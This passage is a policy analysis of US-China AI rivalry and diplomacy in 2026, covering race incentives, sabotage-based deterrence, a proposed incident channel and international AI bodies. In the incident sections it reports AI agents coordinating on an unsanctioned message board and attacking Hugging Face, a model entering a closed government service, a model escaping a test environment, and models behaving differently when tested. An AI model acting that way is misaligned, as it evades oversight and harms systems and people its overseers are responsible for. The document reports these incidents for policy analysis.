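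China's handling of chips supports this view. Its companies bought very few of the H200 chips that Washington had approved for sale, most likely because Beijing was holding the companies back. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought everything depended on reaching it first, would probably have taken the chips. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is also mainly about spreading AI through the economy.

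The main objection is that Beijing's plans may be secret, or may change. Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a path towards it in September 2025. Chinese companies also release models close to the frontier, so the state could decide to race later without starting far behind. China's draft export controls on AI, from October 2026, are a small step towards the secrecy of a real arms race.

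Neither the new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence" nor the success of Kimi K3 is good evidence about whether a smaller gap makes cooperation more or less likely. The dialogue uses "superintelligence" in the Trump administration's broad sense, so China's participation doesn't mean that its leaders are pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense. Kimi K3's success demonstrates Moonshot's abilities, but it isn't evidence of the Politburo's goals.

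The public evidence suggests that China's leaders want to be strong in AI and independent of American technology, but not that they are staking everything on superintelligence. This matters because believing there is a race can help create one. In the example at r = 0.4, a state that wrongly expects its rival to rush will rush too, and both may end up with about 0.25 instead of 0.70. A state that wrongly expects its rival to test, and tests too, gets 0.24, almost the same as if it had rushed. At r = 0.1, the same mistake leaves it with 0.36 instead of 0.57. People who think the dangers of AI are small therefore have more reason to assume that China will rush than people who think the dangers are large.

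### Could each side stop the other?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under their proposal, neither state would try to dominate the world through superintelligence because the other could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

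A narrow gap would matter less under this kind of deterrence, because neither state could count on keeping what it gained by rushing. But sabotage would have to be fairly reliable. In the game at r = 0.1, if successful sabotage turned a lead into an even outcome and did no other harm, it would have to succeed about three times in four before a state would no longer be better off rushing when the other state tests.

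Neither side could probably stop the other from pulling ahead through sabotage or attack. Rendall and colleagues think cyberattacks might not work, and find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A state would also need to notice a breakthrough in time, and laboratories can have their best models for weeks before outsiders do. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so a state might take great risks if it could see that its rival was about to pull far ahead. Improving hacking skills make sabotage easier to attempt, though they also help defenders.

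This kind of deterrence is therefore a weak basis for stability and could start a war. Taiwan produces much of the world's advanced chips, which makes a crisis there even more dangerous.

### How the two governments see the stakes

Bessent has described coming second as a disaster. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Such beliefs make rushing more attractive. In the worked example, if trailing is worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, rushing is the better response to a rush until r reaches about 0.86.

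In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination. American models led throughout 2026 without giving Washington anything like control over China. But short leads could matter more if AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of fading. Amodei says that using AI to improve AI has greatly sped up progress since the summer.

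Events in 2026 also gave both governments reason to think that rushing is more dangerous than they had assumed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Amodei warned that a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Such an attack would cross borders, which supports the assumption in both models that a catastrophe hurts everyone.

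The two governments would also have to agree on roughly how large the danger is. Suppose one puts r at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. The first will rush whatever happens. The second would rather that both tested, but if it knows the first's estimate, it will narrowly prefer to rush too. Shared evidence about what AI systems can do and how they fail could therefore make restraint more likely, even if the gap between the two countries stayed the same.

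## What have the United States and China agreed?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They had also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi also agreed in November to keep humans involved in major military actions, but the Chinese account of their meeting doesn't mention this. None of these agreements limits what either country's companies may build, and neither government has explained how the incident channel would work.

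### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI followed a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California in November 2023. At that meeting, China also agreed to resume talks between the two countries' armed forces (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese account of the meeting.

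Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A meeting without technical results could therefore still be useful to Beijing. In August 2024 the Chinese account of talks between Wang Yi, the country's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, pointed to a second round on AI (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but that round never took place under Biden.

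Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The Lima statement required little change from either side, because American policy already required human control of nuclear launches and China had no known plan to automate them. The statement calls for prudence with military AI in general, but sets no rule for AI systems that analyse satellite and radar data to warn of incoming missiles. This is a large gap, because if such a system wrongly reports an attack, a leader with a few minutes to respond controls the decision only in a formal sense.

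The Geneva talks ended when Trump returned to office. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the talks were staffed. Center and Chhabra held posts that a new president can refill or abolish, and Center's post ended with the change of administration.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The next chance to cooperate came two years after the Geneva talks. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, and its hacking ability worried officials in Washington and Beijing. Trump visited Beijing in May, and on 14 May Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026).

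Five days later, China confirmed only part of this. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments. He spoke of both promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

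A protocol like Bessent's would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so either the protocol did not yet exist or it did not cover open-weight releases, the most obvious way for a criminal group to get a powerful model.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September. Bessent then announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. Xinhua said only that they had discussed AI-related issues. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the AI talks did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted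 the proposal.

Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Geneva talks came earlier, but diplomats and security officials ran them.

After Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments published lists of results. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents".

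The two texts are so close that officials must have negotiated the wording. They differ on the date, since a meeting in October would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. They also differ on the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name matters little, but the mismatch is a reason to check other American accounts of what Xi accepted.

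The Chinese list also includes a promise to produce, "as soon as possible", a memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication and prevention. That is a separate project, and its text doesn't mention AI.

Officials on both sides soon said they did not see the dialogue as the start of global AI governance, though for different reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". When asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026)).

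### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither testing nor human judgement.

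Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
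- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first commitment covers every military decision, including whether a drone should fire at a single vehicle. The other two cover only major actions, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major, so it is unclear whether an AI agent's attack on an enemy's power grid would count. Being "involved" is also weaker than the "control" that both countries endorsed in Lima, since an officer who approves a long list of targets chosen by a machine is involved even without time to check any of them.

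The Chinese account doesn't confirm any of the three. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is a general statement by one leader and doesn't mention military decisions. The report does use the word "agreed" elsewhere, about drawing up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Foreign Ministry's account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism either, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

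Neither government appears to have published a joint text. Most likely, Trump and Xi both endorsed the principle in conversation, and Bessent later made it sound more definite. It is also possible that Beijing privately accepted a firmer commitment. But Bessent had reasons to present the trip as a success, and in the same interview he overstated what the new chip rule had achieved. Until China confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding is much weaker evidence of Chinese policy than the Lima statement.

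It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments had announced no separate date for it, and there seems to have been no public report of one by early December. They may have met quietly, postponed the round or counted the Shenzhen meeting as the round, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced on 19 November that the new Board of Trade, which handles tariff cuts, had met by video six days earlier. Because China publicised that meeting, its silence about AI is weak evidence that officials held no separate round.

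On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. That opposition is compatible with a promise between two governments about their own armed forces, but unless Trump changes his mind, it rules out turning such a promise into a worldwide rule while he is president.

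### How would the incident channel work?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The real hotline, which opened in 1963, was a pair of teleprinter links. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The agreement that created the hotline specified the cables and equipment and required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it let the leaders decide when to use the hotline.

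In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union added a separate agreement on nuclear accidents, which settled most of what the hotline agreement had left open. The United States and China have not yet added an equivalent agreement to their AI channel.

| | US-Soviet hotline and accident agreement | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it | Operators on duty day and night at both ends | Not public |
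| What calls for a warning | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war | A "serious" incident, not defined |
| How fast | Immediately | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no public deadline |
| What follows | The country whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless | Not public |

Eight years passed between the two Soviet agreements, and the channel agreed in September may also need time to develop a full set of rules. But a definition of an incident matters more for this channel than it did for the hotline in its early years, when the superpowers used it mainly for crises that both already knew about, such as the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. An AI incident may be known only to one company, so someone has to recognise it as one that the other country should hear about.

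A warning about runaway agents has to reach people who can block traffic or shut down servers within hours and are on duty at night. Bessent and He negotiated the idea, but treasuries and trade ministries don't normally do this kind of work. In the United States, responding could fall to CAISI, the cyber defence agency or the National Security Council, and in China to the Cyberspace Administration or the police.

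Military hotlines between the two countries have worked poorly. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China has often withheld military contact when it is angry, which is when American officials most want it.

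An AI warning should be easier to receive than a call from a defence secretary, because the recipient only has to read it. But it is harder to send, because the sending government has to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do. The main danger is therefore that a government won't send a warning, not that the other government won't answer.

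### The Hugging Face test

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test case for the channel, because it was serious and nobody in either government had ordered it. The evaluation group METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Neither government had to warn the other, because the channel did not exist until September. If it had existed earlier, whether a warning was required would depend on which of Bessent's descriptions applied. In September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security, and in November of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The table applies both descriptions to the Hugging Face attack and two other incidents from 2026. It takes the September description to mean threats to the other country's security.

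| Incident | If any serious incident with a country's own models counts | If it must threaten the other country's security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The United States warns China | Probably no warning |
| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service | The United States perhaps warns China | No warning |
| Kimi K3 gets out of a closed test environment in Britain | China perhaps warns the United States, if it finds out | No warning |

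Under the broad description, the United States would have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attackers and the victim were both American. Under the narrow one, it probably wouldn't have had to. Arguably it should have, because Hugging Face distributes most of the leading Chinese open-weight models, and an intruder who altered those files could have harmed their users around the world. China would have had nothing to report under either description, because no Chinese model had attacked anyone.

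In the Australian case, which EconoTimes describes, OpenAI's model entered a government system from abroad, although the company found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The case shows another limit of a channel between Washington and Beijing, which would not have warned Australia, the country that most needed a warning.

Open-weight models make the broad description hard to apply to China. Anyone can run Kimi K3, so a serious incident could happen in Texas or Brazil without Moonshot or the Chinese government knowing. China could not fully comply with a rule that made each country responsible for its models everywhere, but a rule limited to models running on each country's territory would miss many serious incidents.

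A government also can't share information about incidents it doesn't know about. The proposed US AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. A group of AI agents can do a great deal of damage in that time. Since November 2025, China has required operators of computer networks to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule is better suited to attacks on a company's network than to attacks by its AI.

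### Would the other side believe a warning?

If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead, the bank's defenders would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions from American servers and might well have suspected the American government. Christopher LaRoche, in an article cited by EconoTimes, warns that the two countries could mistake a technical event for an attack because they lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety China makes the same point about malfunctioning systems.

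A message saying that the intrusion was an accident would help, but a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message. Suppose that China initially thinks accident and attack equally likely. If the United States would report a real accident with probability a, and would falsely claim an accident with probability q, then

chance of an attack after a message = q / (q + a)

chance of an attack after silence = (1 − q) / ((1 − q) + (1 − a)).

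With a at 0.9 and q at 0.5, a message lowers the chance of an attack from 50% to 36%, while silence raises it to 83%. A channel could therefore make some incidents more dangerous. If Beijing expects Washington to report nearly every accident, but OpenAI hasn't yet told Washington about one, Beijing will take the silence as strong evidence of an attack. If Beijing knew that Washington reported only a fifth of accidents in the first few days, the same silence would lower the chance to about 38%.

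These numbers are invented, but they suggest two improvements. First, companies would need to report quickly to their own governments. Otherwise, neither country could safely treat silence as a sign of hostility. Second, a warning should include evidence that a real attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the addresses the agents are using and when the company will shut them down. The recipient could then check whether the attack stops at that time.

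### Supporters and sceptics

Some former American officials support the talks for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking to Chinese officials shows Washington where China is going with AI and what its weaknesses are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking how else the United States could exploit those weaknesses. This is a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little, and Beijing can learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

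Other supporters want modest exchanges that could grow. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on 6 October. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, instead of first negotiating what each must disclose. He also stressed that the talks should be official, because Chinese participants need approval from the top. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something between cooperation and unbridled competition.

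Chinese supporters make a similar case. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was the most doubtful participant at the Brookings discussion. He said arms control wasn't a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data that such talks need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. Chan and Sheehan weren't proposing an arms treaty either. The main difference is that Chan sees small steps as a basis for further agreements, while Lewis's objections apply to most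 of the agreements that might follow.

The results so far fit the modest expectations for the talks. Participants at Brookings hoped the November round would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue and create a channel for communicating about cross-border incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible. By early December, the governments had announced neither a schedule for further rounds nor a working channel.

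CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that although the September summit produced no breakthroughs, analysts valued it for setting up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. The groups can only do that if officials meet between summits.

### Why do finance and trade officials lead the talks?

Bessent's interest in AI began earlier in the year, when financial institutions warned him that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). Bessent was already Washington's main negotiator with He Lifeng, so the two men added AI to their existing talks.

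This arrangement has advantages over the Geneva one. Trade negotiators meet often, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes their channel as relatively frequent and stable. Bessent and He can also take a proposal straight to their presidents. They turned the incident channel from a proposal in New York into part of a summit agreement in only a few days, whereas the Geneva officials never held a second meeting.

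But negotiators could offer or withhold progress on AI safety to get lower tariffs or more soybean purchases, and a breakdown in the trade talks could stop the AI talks too. The Fudan analysis predicted that the dialogue would lean towards trade matters, including export controls. The New York talks kept chip controls separate, but the same officials deal with both. The Treasury helped write the November rule on renting chips abroad, and Bessent has threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation.

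So far the AI talks have survived this. The United States announced the chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still used the meeting to call for more coordination on AI risks. That is encouraging, though both leaders wanted the wider relationship to look good at the time.

Expertise is a more immediate problem. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected the two sides to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Finance and trade officials can agree that they need definitions of a frontier model and an incident, but people who test models will have to write them. Neither government has said publicly which of its technical bodies will take part.

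Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their officials still have to settle the tariff cuts there, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the leaders will have to divide their time between these issues and AI.

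## Which international bodies still include both powers?

The United States and China both belong to the UN and the G20, and both endorsed the declaration of the last large AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. None of these has produced binding limits on AI. Few bodies that do technical work, such as testing models, include both countries. China's new organisation, WAICO, doesn't include the United States and had apparently not begun to operate by early December.

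| Body | United States | China | What it can do | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Takes part | Takes part | Issue non-binding declarations | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| Network of testing institutes | Member | Not a member | Run joint tests and compare methods | Joint test of AI agents, 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Did not back the 2026 edition | Backs it | Summarise the evidence on risks | Second edition, February 2026 |
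| UN scientific panel | Voted against its line-up | Supports it | Report on the evidence without prescribing policy | 40 experts appointed, February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Takes part | Takes part | Hold a yearly discussion | First session, July 2026 |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host | Train officials, coordinate policy and standards | Chinese ratification, November 2026 |
| G20 | Member | Member | Agree statements by consensus | British proposal for a compact in 2027 |
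| Military AI summits | Attends | Attends | Issue non-binding declarations | Declaration that neither signed, February 2026 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Takes part | Takes part | Negotiate a treaty by consensus | Draft text |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". More than two years passed before both countries signed another summit declaration.

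| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first count | Signed | Signed |

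The Seoul statement was the most specific of the four. Ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that would give real help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not sign. In Paris, the focus shifted towards inclusion and sustainability, and the statement left out the thresholds. The United States and Britain both refused to sign it. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there, while Britain complained that the text was unclear about global governance and avoided hard questions about national security.

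The New Delhi declaration called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed several voluntary projects. Washington and Beijing could both endorse it easily because it required almost nothing of them. Four summits are too few to establish a trend, but the text with the most signatures had the fewest commitments, and China did not sign the one with the most precise commitment. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

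### The testing network

The network of government testing institutes grew out of a leaders' session at the Seoul summit in which China did not take part. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. At the end of 2025 the members removed "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

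Members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. In 2025 they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks, in several languages. Comparing results is useful because small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the scores, as the first exercise showed in 2024. A Chinese and an American laboratory that tested the same model separately could honestly reach different results, and outside the network they have no routine way to find out why.

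China has no single equivalent of UK AISI or CAISI. Early in 2025 it set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that includes Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, mainly to represent the country abroad. The association would be an awkward fit for the network even if politics allowed it to join. Some of the network members' work involves unpublished hacking tests, and CAISI's official tasks include evaluating the systems of "adversaries". Keeping China out makes it easier for the members to share such material, but it also leaves the best-equipped group of government testers without a Chinese member to help interpret tests of Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight models.

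Kenya is an exception to the division. It helped to found the testing network, and Magliveras (2026), an analysis of WAICO's founding agreement by a professor of international law, lists it among the signatories, so a country can evidently belong to both.

### Who summarises the evidence?

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say on the content. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and about 30 countries backed it, including the United States and China. China backed the second edition in February 2026, but the United States did not.

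The American withdrawal made little difference to the report's content, since researchers at American institutions still took part. It matters more for how governments can use the report. Negotiators could have treated its findings as facts both sides had already accepted, but now only China has accepted them. The report also found that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave differently. This matters for any agreement that depends on testing, because a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

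The UN has since created a second body for much the same job. The process began with an advisory group of 39 experts, which reported in September 2024 that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it had examined, while 118 countries belonged to none. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, and its yearly reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending any. The panel is not allowed to cover military AI.

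The United States had allowed the resolution to pass but objected to the panel. When the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. It nevertheless includes American and Chinese experts, making it one of the few official bodies in which scientists from the two countries assess AI risks together. The panel will probably have little influence in Washington while the administration rejects the body that appointed it.

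The Global Dialogue met for the first time in July 2026. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. Both positions concern economic policy, and neither addresses what to do about a model that can break into a company's network. The Dialogue was unlikely to settle that question because its rules provide for a summary by the two chairs instead of a negotiated agreement. Magliveras finds that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty and that neither new body can produce binding rules.

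China and the United States can still agree on a text at the UN. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Like the New Delhi declaration, neither resolution prohibited any activity.

### WAICO's founding agreement

In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, signed an agreement to establish it, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but Caixin Global notes that WAICO is independent of the UN system. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

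Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed at the end of July, according to CCTV News, and the total had reached 38 by November. Besides China, the largest economies among the publicly known signatories are Brazil, Russia and Indonesia. India and the G7 members are not among them. Many countries attended the governance meeting held alongside the launch without joining. About 80 countries and organisations were there, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

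The agreement gives WAICO four aims, as Magliveras sets them out:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all
- to expand cooperation and create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it
- to address AI's risks together

WAICO covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it. It is also supposed to align its work with the UN's. Any country can apply to join, and members must give at least a year's notice before leaving.

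There are two organs, a Council of all the members, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session. It needs two-thirds of the members present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a decision takes two-thirds of those present and voting. The smallest number of members that can carry a decision, if everyone present votes, is therefore about

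2/3 × 2/3 × members = 4/9 of the members.

If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those, less than half the membership, could make a decision. (For the original 29, Magliveras gives the number needed for a decision as 13, but two-thirds of a quorum of 20 rounds up to 14.) China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto.

WAICO has probably not formally started work. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, and three days later Xinhua quoted the Foreign Ministry as saying that China was the first country to do so. No second ratification had become public by early December. The ministry described getting the organisation into operation as something still to be done.

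The low threshold should let WAICO start soon, but possibly with very few members. Magliveras worries that with only three members, two would make a quorum and one could take a decision alone. That could happen only if the other abstained and abstentions didn't count as votes, since a two-thirds majority of two votes requires both. His broader concern is still reasonable, because an organisation with three members would be a Chinese project with two partners under any voting rules.

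### Development body or Chinese instrument?

Chinese officials present WAICO as a response to the needs of poorer countries, and they have evidence for this. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called it an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres said in Shanghai that every nation needed "a seat at the table", and the 118 countries outside all seven earlier initiatives have good reason to want one. Members also seem to want practical help more than rules. Cambodia's prime minister asked for access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office.

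China's early statements put more emphasis on rules. In 2025 a Foreign Ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A year later Xinhua listed three priorities, with training and access to technology first. It also reported that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. That reassures a government that also buys American chips, but it is a poor start for a body meant to manage severe risks, because a useful limit on dangerous models would constrain someone's development.

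The promised help is modest so far. At the launch, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. If they all went to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get about 27 a year. He also promised AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are Chinese national programmes, which China could have run without a new organisation.

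That is one reason to suspect a political purpose. China proposed WAICO, chose the host city and ratified first. The agreement also lets corporations contribute money with the Council's approval, so Chinese technology companies could help fund WAICO. Its work on standards may matter most. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. Six of those states have signed the agreement. If dozens of countries adopt standards written around Chinese models and chips, their ministries will find Chinese products easier to buy. Magliveras also cites a Carnegie Endowment analyst's suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN.

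The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade ago, is a useful comparison for WAICO. The United States urged its allies to stay away, but Britain, Germany and France joined and helped shape the bank's rules, which turned out fairly similar to the World Bank's. China holds about a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block major decisions. It has no such power in WAICO, but it may have more influence there in practice, since no Western country has joined to argue for different rules and most members have little AI industry of their own.

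Both readings are probably right. China can gain influence by supplying what poorer countries want, and those countries can benefit from accepting it. Either way, WAICO is an unlikely place for the United States and China to agree on safety. The United States would have to apply to join a Shanghai-based organisation whose members include Russia and Iran, and Trump rejects global AI rules altogether.

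### Military AI

Both powers have become less involved in the main international forum on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

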